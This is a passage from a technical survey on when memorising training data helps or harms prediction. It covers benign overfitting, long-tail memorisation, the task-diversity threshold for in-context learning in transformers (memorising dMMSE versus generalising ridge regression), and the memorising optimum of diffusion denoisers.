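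When the inputs have infinitely many dimensions and a fixed covariance, few patterns of variance meet the conditions. For example, variances of the form $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$ meet them only when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta > 1$. The conditions are much easier to meet when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples.

All of these conditions concern the data-generating process, including the source of the test inputs. Suppose we apply the fitted model from the example to inputs whose weak features have variance 1 instead of 0.001. The target still depends only on the strong feature, but the leaked noise rises a thousandfold, from $0.01\sigma^2$ to $10\sigma^2$, so the weights that predicted well under the original process now predict badly.

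Whether overfitting is benign can depend on the shape of the input distribution as well as its variances. Barzilai and Shamir extend benign overfitting to many norms other than $\ell_2$ and to non-Gaussian inputs, but find that the $\ell_1$ norm behaves differently. Earlier work had shown that the smallest-$\ell_1$ fit can overfit benignly when the inputs are Gaussian. Barzilai and Shamir prove that when the inputs are scaled coin flips (plus or minus a fixed value), the excess risk of this fit can grow at least in proportion to $\sigma^2 \log n$.

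### A soft preference for simple fits

Neural networks have no equally exact condition, and fitting the training data does not by itself guarantee that a network will generalise. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*, prove that for almost any distribution with well-separated classes there is a network that fits all $N$ training examples, has roughly $\sqrt{N}$ parameters and does not generalise. Their theorem does not show whether ordinary training would ever find such a network.

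Wilson argues that ordinary training usually avoids such solutions because of a soft inductive bias. For his penalised polynomial, with coefficients $w_j$, he suggests the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\log p(y \mid f) + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1,$$

where the first term measures the fit and the second is the penalty. Even a 150th-order polynomial with a penalty of this type gives reasonable fits to both simple and complicated curves. Wilson also compared a penalised 15th-order polynomial with ordinary polynomials of order 2 and 15 on three problems. The penalised one did as well as the others or better at every size of training set.

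The one-case example shows why a soft bias can work better than a hard restriction. If the penalty on $w_1^2$ is 16 times the penalty on $w_2^2$, the exact fit with the smallest total penalty is $(0.08, 2.46)$, which nearly ignores the first feature. If we then add a second training case with input $(1, 0)$ and target 1, the only exact fit is $(1, 2)$, whatever the penalty. A model without the first feature would still predict 0 for $(1, 0)$, however much data it was trained on.

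Wilson uses "benign overfitting" more loosely than Bartlett and colleagues do. For him, it means that a model able to fit noise still generalises well on structured data. They require near-optimal predictions from a model that has fitted the noise in its training data. The Gaussian process that Wilson fitted to partly corrupted image labels meets his definition, but its accuracy falls steadily as the share of wrong labels rises. His account explains why a flexible model need not predict badly on fairly clean data, but it does much less to explain how a model could fit many wrong labels without harming its predictions.

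A preference for simple fits also helps only to the extent that it matches the data-generating process. The polynomial penalty helps when low powers account for most of the pattern, but it would hurt if the true curve were $x^{15}$ and there were few data points. Wilson answers this concern with empirical evidence that both neural networks and real-world data tend towards low Kolmogorov complexity, and that this tendency is stronger in larger networks. He also cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found some with a low loss. The resulting networks generalised comparably to trained ones, in line with Madhow and Wang's theorem on randomly chosen weights.

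### When the best predictor has to fit the noise

Benign overfitting means that fitting the noise does little harm. In *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, Cheng and Barber (2026) show that the best possible predictor must fit most of the noise in some linear problems and leave most of it unfitted in others. Which case applies depends on the size of the noise relative to the prior.

In this setup, the labels are $y = X\theta + \text{noise}$, and there are at least as many weights as examples. The true weights $\theta$ come from a prior $\pi$, which is part of the data-generating process. Training error is the average squared distance from the noisy labels, so an interpolating fit has training error 0, while the true weights would have an expected training error of $\sigma^2$, the noise variance. A training error far below $\sigma^2$ means the model has fitted noise.

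The simplest case is a single quantity with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1, which someone measures once with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The best estimate after a reading of $y$ is $y/(1 + \sigma^2)$, and its expected training error is

$$\frac{\sigma^4}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

This is about 1% of the noise variance when $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, so the best estimate nearly repeats the reading, and about 99% when $\sigma^2 = 100$, so the best estimate nearly ignores it. In this setting, memorising means trusting a measurement that is far more precise than the prior guess.

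For other priors Cheng and Barber need two numbers. Let $p$ be the probability density of the noiseless outputs $X\theta$, and let the prior have mean zero. Then

$$V_\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac1n\|X\theta\|^2\Big], \qquad J_\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac1n\|\nabla\log p(X\theta)\|^2\Big].$$

$V_\pi$ is the overall variance of the outputs. $J_\pi$, the *Fisher information*, is large when the density has sharp peaks or ridges. The inverse $1/J_\pi$ is never larger than $V_\pi$, and the two are equal only for a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction. The training error of the best predictor always lies between two bounds:

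$$\frac{\sigma^4}{V_\pi+\sigma^2} \;\le\; \text{optimal training error} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^4}{1/J_\pi+\sigma^2}.$$

Two thresholds follow:

- When $\sigma^2 \le 1/J_\pi$, any method with a training error above $J_\pi\sigma^4$ predicts worse than the optimum. If the noise variance is a tenth of $1/J_\pi$, for instance, the best method must have a training error of at most a tenth of the noise variance.
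- When $\sigma^2 \ge V_\pi$, any method with a training error below $\sigma^2 - V_\pi$ predicts worse than the optimum. If the noise variance is ten times $V_\pi$, the best method must leave at least 90% of it unfitted.

In a large problem with twice as many weights as examples and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the optimal training error depends on the prior. If the prior spreads the weights evenly in all directions, with $V_\pi = 1$, then $1/J_\pi$ is 0.5 and the optimal training error is at most about 2% of the noise variance. If instead all but $n/2$ of the weights are zero and the learner knows which ones, the optimal training error is about half the noise variance, and a method that fits much more of the noise predicts worse. The same inputs and labels could have come from either prior, so the training data alone do not determine how closely a model should fit them.

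The learner often expects only a few weights to be non-zero but does not know which. Cheng and Barber study priors that put nearly all the variance on a few unknown weights and leave a small share $\eta$ to the rest. The threshold $1/J_\pi$ then shrinks roughly in proportion to $\eta$, so near-interpolation is necessary only when the noise is tiny.

The paper gives no simple rule for the range between the two thresholds. In one of its simulations, the outputs cluster tightly around −1 and 1. With moderate noise, the best predictor can assign each reading to its cluster and discard almost all the noise. With more noise, the clusters overlap and the predictor fits a larger share of the noise. With still more, it goes back to ignoring the readings. The optimal degree of fit therefore goes up and down as the noise increases.

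"Harmful" in this theory can mean a very small loss. A method whose training error differs from the optimum has an excess prediction error of at least

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_\Sigma}\left(\sqrt{\text{its training error}} - \sqrt{\text{optimal training error}}\right)^2,$$

where $\lambda_\Sigma$ is about $(1 + \sqrt{d/n})^2$ for $d$ weights and $n$ examples under standard assumptions. In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features and 100 examples, $\lambda_\Sigma$ is about 121. A learner who knew that only the strong feature mattered would leave nearly all the noise unfitted, so interpolation must cost at least about $0.008\sigma^2$. That agrees well with the leak of $0.01\sigma^2$ calculated there. Interpolation in that example is harmful by Cheng and Barber's definition and benign by that of Bartlett and colleagues.

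### Rare examples and the long tail

Feldman makes a similar argument about rare kinds of example in classification. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds photographed close up, in foliage or in the sky. In a *long-tailed* mixture, rare subpopulations together make up a substantial share of all cases, so a training set will contain many *singletons*, each the only example of its subpopulation. If a model can't infer a singleton's label from the other data, it can fit that example only by storing the label.

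Storage pays if more cases of the same kind will turn up. If the subpopulation has a frequency of about $1/n$, the stored label helps with roughly one new case in every $n$. If the example was an outlier from a far rarer subpopulation, the stored label is almost never of use. A learner with only one example cannot tell which it is, so the value of storing it depends on the average frequency of subpopulations that appear exactly once:

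$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]},$$

where the process determines how the frequency $\alpha$ varies between subpopulations. Feldman proves that a model's expected error exceeds the optimum by at least $\tau_1$ for each singleton that it fails to fit.

Suppose that some subpopulations have frequency $1/n$ and a hundred times as many have frequency $1/(100n)$. About 27% of singletons then come from the more frequent kind, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.28/n$. If only the rarer kind exists, $\tau_1$ is $0.01/n$. Storing the same training example therefore helps about 28 times as much when both kinds exist.

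Feldman's illustration uses a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common subpopulation has frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, and about 17% of the examples are singletons. The optimal error is about 15% for ten equally common classes, and a model that does not fit the singletons has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

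Storing a wrong label can be worthwhile if it is the learner's best guess given the rest of the data. But when a mislabelled example belongs to a well-represented subpopulation, the learner can infer the right label from similar examples, and storing the wrong one can do harm. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

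Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the argument on standard image collections. They scored each training example by how much including it in training raises the probability that the network labels it correctly. They trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data and compared those trained with a given example to those trained without it, because retraining without each example in turn would have taken millions of runs. The same comparison on a test image gives the *influence* of the training example on that image.

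About 32% of ImageNet training examples had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by 2.6. This difference is modest, and the stronger evidence comes from pairs of training and test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for training images with a memorisation score of at least 0.25 that raised the accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15.

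| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training images in these pairs, which were at most about 2% of the training set. Overall test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 influenced test images it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Most of these stored images therefore helped with one or two similar test images and almost nothing else, as Feldman's model predicts.

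Some of this benefit comes from the way people assembled the collections. When the influence exceeded 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. Storing one of them helps only if the new cases include other shots from that series, and photographs of new scenes would not. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4. Those pairs look very similar but mostly come from different series, so they are better evidence for the long-tail argument.

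Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, found another way that memorising examples can help prediction. In their linear model, each input contains a few features out of many, most of them rare. Suppose a feature appears in only one training case, alongside common features whose weights the other cases determine. Fitting that case exactly then determines the rare feature's weight too. The smallest-norm fit can therefore predict new inputs that combine several rare features, even if no training case combined them. If two rare features had only appeared together, the data would determine just their joint effect, as with the single case $(1, 2)$. The proof relies on such overlaps being uncommon.

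They also trained networks to add the digits in three images, and inserted handwritten characters from another collection, with each kind of character appearing exactly once. Networks that processed each image separately and memorised the training data could handle new inputs with two of these characters. Networks did significantly worse when strong weight decay kept them from memorising, or when their architecture did not let them combine what they learned. Here too the benefit of memorising depends on the data-generating process, because the test cases reused the rare characters in new combinations.

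### Label errors that return on new cases

In the linear examples, label errors have little effect on predictions because their influence is spread across thousands of weak features. In image classifiers, similar errors often appear in the predictions. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, relabelled the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as "animal" or "object", then switched each cat to "object" with probability 30%, which made about 3% of all labels wrong. They trained a WideResNet, a standard image network, until it fitted all 50,000 training labels. On test images, it classified roughly 30% of cats as objects and treated other animals largely as before, although the training labels had no separate class for cats.

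Nakkiran and Bansal call this *distributional generalisation*. Ordinary generalisation compares only the average error on training and test data. They compare the averages of many functions $T$ of the input and the model's output:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{train}}\big[T(x, f(x))\big] \approx \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{test}}\big[T(x, f(x))\big].$$

One such function records whether the input is a cat that the model has labelled "object". An interpolating model outputs the training labels on the training set, so on new cases it reproduces the frequencies of those labels, including errors. It behaves as if it drew a label at random from those that such an image tends to receive, whereas the most accurate classifier would always choose the most common one.

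The nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the most similar training image, shows how this can happen. The nearest neighbour of a new cat is usually another cat, and 30% of the training cats are labelled "object", so the method labels about 30% of new cats "object" too. Nakkiran and Bansal prove a version of their claim for this method and find the same pattern in neural networks, kernel methods and decision trees. Taking a vote among many neighbours would usually correct the errors, but the method would no longer fit every training label.

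The network is wrong about roughly 30% of cats if it is scored against what the pictures show. Its score against the labels annotators would give depends on the kind of error they make. Suppose 30% of cats are asleep and annotators always label sleeping cats as objects. A network that learns this habit agrees with the annotators on every cat but mislabels the 30% that are asleep.

In the experiment, however, the errors were random, so a classifier can reproduce their rate but cannot predict which images will get them. The network would agree with a fresh set of equally careless annotators on only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of cats, while a classifier that labelled every cat "animal" would agree with them on 70%. The network is still better for forecasting how many cats the annotators will label as objects, because it gives the right figure, 30%, while the other classifier gives zero.

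## Two optimal predictors for the same regression data

Regression with transformers is an unusually clear example of one dataset with two optimal predictors, because both predictors have exact formulas. A *transformer* is the type of neural network behind today's language models. A trained transformer can often do a new task when its input includes a few worked examples, with no change to its weights. This ability is called *in-context learning*.

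Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied this ability with artificial tasks. They drew $M$ weight vectors from a standard Gaussian distribution and kept them fixed. Each vector $w$ defines a *task*, a linear rule that turns inputs into outputs. To make a training sequence, they picked one of the $M$ tasks at random and generated pairs from

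$$y = w \cdot x + \varepsilon,$$

with fresh Gaussian inputs $x$ and fresh noise $\varepsilon$ of variance $\sigma^2$. The transformer had to predict each $y$ from its $x$ and the earlier pairs in the sequence. No sequence ever occurred twice, so the thing to memorise was the list of $M$ weight vectors.

After training, a new sequence might come from one of the same $M$ tasks or from a new task drawn from the Gaussian. These are two different data-generating processes for the test sequences. They give the training data the same probability, since they differ only in where later tasks come from.

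### Deriving the two predictors

Suppose that a sequence has supplied some pairs so far, with the inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the outputs in a vector $y$. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error uses the average of all candidate weight vectors, each weighted by its prior probability and by how well it explains the pairs:

$$p(w \mid X, y) \;\propto\; p(w)\,\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w\cdot x_j)^2\Big).$$

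A predictor that uses this average is *Bayes-optimal* for the prior $p(w)$, meaning that no other predictor has a lower expected error when tasks are drawn from that prior.

If new tasks come only from the $M$ seen ones, the prior gives each of them probability $1/M$, and the average is

$$\hat w_{\text{dMMSE}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{\exp\big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i\cdot x_j)^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_l\cdot x_j)^2\big)}\; w_i .$$

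Raventós and colleagues call this estimator dMMSE, for "discrete minimum mean squared error". It is the *memorising predictor* for this problem because it needs the list of seen tasks.

If new tasks come from the standard Gaussian, the prior contributes a factor $\exp(-\|w\|^2/2)$. The exponent is then quadratic in $w$, so the weighted distribution is itself Gaussian and its average lies at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives *ridge regression*:

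$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

This is the *generalising predictor*, which doesn't depend on the seen tasks. As the noise shrinks to zero, it becomes the smallest-norm fit from the section on benign overfitting. The same arithmetic applies to image denoisers, with training images in place of seen tasks.

### A case with one weight

Suppose each task has a single weight $w$, the two seen tasks are $w = -1$ and $w = +1$, and the noise variance is 0.25. A new sequence starts with the input $x = 1$ and the output $y = 0.5$.

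The task $+1$ misses this output by 0.5 and gets a weight of $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$, while the task $-1$ misses it by 1.5 and gets $e^{-4.5} \approx 0.01$. The memorising predictor therefore puts about 98% of the total weight on $+1$ and 2% on $-1$, which gives an estimate of 0.96. Ridge gives $0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.40$. The table shows each estimate's expected squared error in $w$, given this one observation.

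| Predictor | Estimate of $w$ | Expected squared error if only the two tasks exist | Expected squared error if tasks are standard Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| dMMSE | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Ridge | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

Each predictor is best under its own process. The penalty for assuming the wrong process is the squared distance between the two estimates, $0.56^2 \approx 0.32$, regardless of which process is the true one.

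More observations remove the penalty for using ridge on a task from the memorising predictor's list, but not the penalty for using the memorising predictor on a new task. Suppose that a new task has a true weight of 0.3, and that ten observations at $x = 1$ average exactly 0.3. Ridge estimates 0.29, while the memorising predictor assigns almost all probability to a weight of 1, the nearest task on its list. If the true weight is instead $+1$, both estimates approach 1 as observations accumulate, and the choice of predictor soon makes little difference.

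### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues compared trained transformers with both predictors while varying $M$. Most of their tasks had 8 dimensions, with 16 examples per sequence and a noise variance of 0.25. Their base model had 8 layers and was trained on 128 million sequences.

With up to about $2^6 = 64$ tasks, the transformer performed like dMMSE, optimally on the seen tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its results moved gradually away from dMMSE and towards ridge. The effect of extra training, however, reversed at a fairly definite point, which the researchers call the *task-diversity threshold*. When they kept the tasks fixed and doubled the number of sequences, models trained on fewer than about $2^{14}$ (16,384) tasks became more like dMMSE, while models trained on $2^{15}$ (32,768) or more became more like ridge.

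Above the threshold, the transformer does worse on its training objective than the memorising predictor, dMMSE, would. The objective is the average squared error on sequences from the $M$ seen tasks, which dMMSE minimises by construction. Training still reached a different solution, and further training brought the model closer to ridge. dMMSE would also have lower error on an ordinary held-out test, because fresh sequences from the seen tasks follow the same process as the training sequences.

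At the threshold, the two predictors still differ clearly on new tasks, despite the large number of seen tasks. This is because, with $2^{15}$ Gaussian tasks in 8 dimensions, a typical new task is roughly 0.9 away from the nearest seen one, while ridge is typically within roughly 0.5 of the true task after 16 examples. Halving the distance to the nearest seen task would take $2^8 = 256$ times as many tasks, and this factor doubles with each added dimension.

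The transformer needed far fewer tasks than that. Its threshold was about $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, so it grew roughly in proportion to the dimension.

The researchers also tested two simpler explanations. The first was that models above the threshold needed more training before they memorised. But a smaller model, with a threshold between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$, kept the same threshold when they trained it four times as long. The second was that the transformer stored the seen tasks imprecisely, and so behaved like a blurred version of dMMSE. They built such a version by replacing each seen task with a small Gaussian cloud, and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this version.

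The threshold also depends on the learning method. Weight decay lowered it but also reduced accuracy, and making the small model deeper or wider raised it.

### A threshold that can be calculated

*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar transition mathematically for a much simpler model. *Attention* is the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input, and the linear version leaves out a normalising step. For regression, the model essentially averages the products $y_j x_j$ over the sequence to get a noisy estimate of $w$, then multiplies that estimate by a matrix learned in training.

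They measured the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on seen ones. For ridge the gap is zero, since ridge ignores which tasks were in the training set. For the linear model, take the limit of a high dimension $d$, long sequences and plentiful training data. With $M$ training tasks, the gap is then

$$\text{gap} \;\propto\; \begin{cases} 1 - M/d & \text{if } M < d,\\ 0 & \text{if } M > d. \end{cases}$$

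With fewer than $d$ training tasks, some directions of the space are unused, and the learned matrix reflects the directions the tasks do use. This source of error disappears once there are more tasks than dimensions. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations agree with the formulas. In ordinary nonlinear transformers with 20, 40 and 80 dimensions, the gap also closed at around one task per dimension, or slightly before.

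That is far from the threshold Raventós and colleagues found, which in 8 dimensions is about 2,000 tasks per dimension or more. Lu and colleagues located the point where new tasks become as easy as seen ones, whereas Raventós and colleagues located the point where further training stops favouring dMMSE. The linear model also cannot compute dMMSE, because its one matrix cannot hold a long list of separate tasks. It therefore has no exact memorising solution to return to, however long it trains.

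Lu and colleagues argue that closing the gap for dMMSE itself would require the number of tasks to grow exponentially with the dimension, which is consistent with the distance calculation above.

### Loss against complexity

If the memorising predictor always has the lower training loss, it is puzzling that training ever finds the other one. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They introduced the names "memorising predictor" and "generalising predictor" and compared transformers with both in three settings:

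- In linear regression, the two predictors are dMMSE and ridge, as before.
- In "balls and urns", each task is an urn with its own mixture of ball types, and the model predicts the next ball drawn. The memorising predictor works out which of the seen urns is likely. The generalising predictor adds one to the count of each type so far and uses the resulting shares.
- In classification, the input is a series of noisy items with labels, followed by a noisy copy of one of them without its label. The memorising predictor recalls the label from training and ignores the series. The generalising predictor finds similar items in the series and copies their labels.

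As a small example of the second setting, suppose there are two colours and the two seen urns contain 20% and 90% red balls. After three red balls and one blue, the generalising predictor gives a probability of $(3+1)/(4+2) = 0.67$ that the next ball is red. The memorising predictor assigns 92% probability to the second urn and gives a probability of 0.84 for red.

In all three settings the transformers mostly behaved like one predictor or the other, depending on the number of tasks and the length of training. Wurgaft and colleagues model a transformer's output as a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs. The weights follow from

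$$\log\frac{p_{\text{mem}}}{p_{\text{gen}}} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big).$$

Here $N$ is the amount of training, and $\Delta L$ is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss on the seen tasks. $K$ is the complexity of each predictor, which they estimate by compressing its code and data into the smallest file they can. The second term acts as a prior that favours short descriptions, the same general type of prior as in Wilson's generalisation bound. They call the scheme *hierarchical* Bayesian because it weighs two predictors that are each already Bayesian.

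Early in training $N$ is small, so the complexity term dominates and the model behaves like the generalising predictor, whose code stays the same length for any number of tasks. The memorising predictor's file has to include every seen task. With few tasks, this costs little and memorising wins almost at once. With a moderate number, the loss term overtakes the complexity term later on, and a model that did well on new tasks begins to do worse on them. Researchers call this *transient generalisation*. The changeover comes at

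$$N^* = \left(\frac{\ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

More tasks increase the complexity gap and usually reduce the loss advantage, so they delay the changeover more than proportionally. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity gap and halving the loss advantage would multiply $N^*$ by 16.

This short equation fits well. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted its three free parameters ($\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$) to the outputs of transformers at various stages of training, for 72 combinations of setting, model size, sequence length and dimension. In regression, the equation accounted for 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions on average. In classification the average agreement was 0.92, and in balls and urns the rank correlation was 0.97. Wider networks memorised more, and the fitted value of $\beta$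 fell with width, which suggests that larger models penalise complexity less.

The researchers fitted the equation only to outputs on sequences from seen tasks, so it is untested as a description of what transformers do with new tasks. The complexity estimate depends on the programming language and the compressor, as explained in the discussion of Kolmogorov complexity. In three of the classification conditions, the estimate did not reproduce the observed preference for memorising, and the researchers multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five to get a good fit. The general account of a trade-off is therefore more secure than this particular measure of complexity.

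The trade-off also bears on whether the transformer should be called Bayesian. Raventós and colleagues put "non-Bayesian" in their title because a transformer above the threshold departs from the Bayes-optimal predictor for the seen tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the same transformer is close to Bayes-optimal for tasks drawn from the Gaussian, and can be for the training data too, given a strong enough prior for simplicity. Whether a transformer is "Bayesian", like whether it "generalises", therefore depends on the assumed data-generating process.

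### Whether longer training always ends in memorising

The two groups disagree about what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues found that additional training only brought the model closer to ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues regard their own regression results as a refutation. With 256 or 512 tasks, their transformers continued to generalise through 100,000 training steps and moved closer to ridge throughout, but they approached dMMSE faster, so in relative terms they were moving towards memorising.

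Both findings can be true, because one concerns the distance to ridge and the other compares two distances. A model that starts far from both predictors can approach both at once. Wurgaft and colleagues think every model would probably move away from ridge given enough training, but their experiments do not show this. In their own formula, $N^*$ can become infinite when there are so many tasks that the two predictors give nearly the same outputs. Many of their transformers also levelled off before fully matching the memorising predictor. Reducing the learning rate during training sometimes corrected this, but in one regression experiment it worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000.

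Later work is consistent with a true threshold. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses tasks that are Markov chains, in which the probability of each symbol depends on the ones before it. The time between the transformer learning the generalising solution and starting to memorise grew steeply with the number of chains $K$, roughly as $(7000 - K)^{-2}$. By that formula, the interval is 36 times longer with 6,000 chains than with 1,000, and it becomes infinite at about 7,000. With more than about 256 chains, the transformer memorised only some of them, and a straight-line extrapolation of that trend suggests it would memorise none beyond about 5,000. Both limits are extrapolations, and the paper presents the existence of a critical diversity as a hypothesis.

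Partial memorisation also shows that a single model can be closer to the memorising predictor on some tasks and to the generalising predictor on others. A weighted average of the two predictors with the same weight for every task would not capture this variation.

There is little dispute when the number of tasks is small. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) tracks training and test losses over time in a model simple enough to analyse. In 10 dimensions with 100 examples per sequence, the training loss fell steadily in every case. The test loss rose during training with 10 tasks but fell steadily with 100 tasks.

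### Networks that learn their own features

The same contrast appears outside regression, in a task where a network must decide whether two inputs are the same or different. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, trained simple multilayer networks on pairs of symbols, which are random vectors with added noise. Under a *memorising prior*, every symbol comes from the training set, so the best decision depends on whether both inputs are likely to be noisy copies of the same training symbol. Under a *generalising prior*, symbols come from the wider distribution, so only the resemblance between the two inputs matters. They tested the networks on new symbols, so the generalising prior is correct by design.

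The outcome depended on what Tong and Pehlevan call *richness*, the degree to which training changes a network's internal features. Given enough training symbols, rich networks reached the best accuracy possible under the generalising prior at every noise level tested. Networks whose features barely changed levelled off at a lower accuracy, although at higher noise they still exceeded the best accuracy possible under the memorising prior. However, when the task was to decide whether two photographs belonged to the same class, the richest network did worse than a moderately rich one, perhaps because it overfitted.

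In a related comparison, *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) tests two in-context learners on outputs that depend on a single weighted sum of the inputs. One learner adapts its features, while the other, a kernel learner, keeps them fixed. As the number of training tasks rose from 24 to 192, the accuracy gap between seen and new tasks narrowed for both. The kernel learner became more accurate on new tasks but less accurate on seen ones, whereas the feature learner mainly improved on new tasks. Generalising can therefore reduce accuracy on seen tasks more for one method than for another.

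### When nobody knows the true task distribution

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the wider distribution themselves. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the optimal predictors require "oracle knowledge" of the statistical model behind the data, which practitioners don't have. Practitioners might object that ridge counts as "generalising" only because the researchers chose a Gaussian distribution to generate the tasks.

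Many tasks together reveal the shape of the distribution they came from, which partly answers this objection. Raventós and colleagues repeated their experiment with weights from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Ridge is no longer optimal in this case. Above the threshold, the transformer instead approached the optimal predictor for the Laplace distribution. It must have learned the distribution's shape from the training tasks, since nobody supplied it.

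A moderately wrong assumption about the shape may also increase the error only slightly. In the case with one weight, suppose tasks come from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2, but the practitioner assumes 1. The practitioner's estimate is then 0.40, while the best estimate is 0.47, and the wrong assumption raises the expected squared error from 0.235 to 0.240. The memorising predictor's error would be 0.48.

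Whether later tasks will come from the seen list or from the wider source cannot be inferred from the training sequences. An electricity company, for example, might train a model on the consumption of 500 households. The memorising predictor is the better choice if the company will only forecast demand for those households, but it needs the generalising one if it is about to take on thousands of new customers. The company can find out which case applies from its business plans, but not from the meter readings. The experimenters have an advantage over a practitioner because they choose where later tasks come from when they set up the test.

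Raventós and colleagues describe the wider distribution as the "ideal" one, made up of the tasks we want a model to be able to learn. Their example is the set of all instructions we want an AI assistant to follow. This description partly states a purpose, and there is no procedure for sampling those instructions as a random number generator samples from the Gaussian.

They also point out that for language it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks or measure their diversity. Even for artificial tasks, there is more than one way to measure diversity. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines it through the low-dimensional subspaces that the tasks occupy. With enough diversity, its models could handle tasks from regions where the training distribution has zero density. Anyone can check whether a regression vector was on the training list, but two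 people could reasonably divide the same web pages into different tasks and so disagree about whether a given request is new to the model.

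## Image generators and the training set as its own distribution

Diffusion models, the neural networks behind many image generators, have a training objective whose exact solution is a short formula. As in the regression experiments, this solution is the best predictor for one data-generating process and a poor one for another. A generator that learned it exactly would only reproduce its training pictures. Since real generators mostly produce new pictures, something must prevent training from reaching the exact solution.

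### From noise to a picture

Training starts with a picture $x$, written as a list of pixel values, and adds random noise to it:

$$y = x + \sigma z,$$

where $z$ holds an independent standard Gaussian number for each pixel and $\sigma$ sets the noise level. The network, called a *denoiser*, receives $y$ and has to return $x$. It sees each picture many times, with fresh noise each time, at levels from barely visible to so strong that almost nothing of the picture remains.

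A sampling program generates a picture by starting from pure noise and applying the denoiser repeatedly. The first pass produces a blurred average of all pictures, because pure noise is compatible with every picture and the average is the best single guess. The program therefore moves the image a small step towards the denoiser's output, usually adds a little new noise, and runs the denoiser again. The outputs become sharper as the noise level falls.

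This works because of a formula from the 1950s. If $p_\sigma$ is the probability density of noisy images, then

$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x \mid y] - y}{\sigma^2}.$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}[x \mid y]$ is the guess at $x$ with the lowest expected squared error, so a step towards it leads to more probable images. A denoiser that is optimal for a given distribution at every noise level therefore generates images as often as they occur in that distribution.

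### The denoiser that minimises the training objective

With training pictures $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the objective at noise level $\sigma$ is

$$\hat R_\sigma(f) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_z\,\|f(x_i + \sigma z) - x_i\|^2.$$

Consider a single noisy image $y$. Any of the training pictures could have produced it, with a density proportional to $\exp(-\|y - x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. The part of the objective that depends on $f(y)$ is therefore proportional to

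$$\sum_{i=1}^n \exp\Big(-\frac{\|y-x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\,\|f(y)-x_i\|^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $f(y)$ to zero gives the exact minimiser:

$$f^*(y) = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i(y)\,x_i, \qquad w_i(y) = \frac{\exp(-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2)}{\sum_{j}\exp(-\|y-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)}.$$

This is a weighted average of the training pictures, with the most weight on those closest to $y$. It has the same form as the memorising predictor for regression, with pictures in place of tasks.

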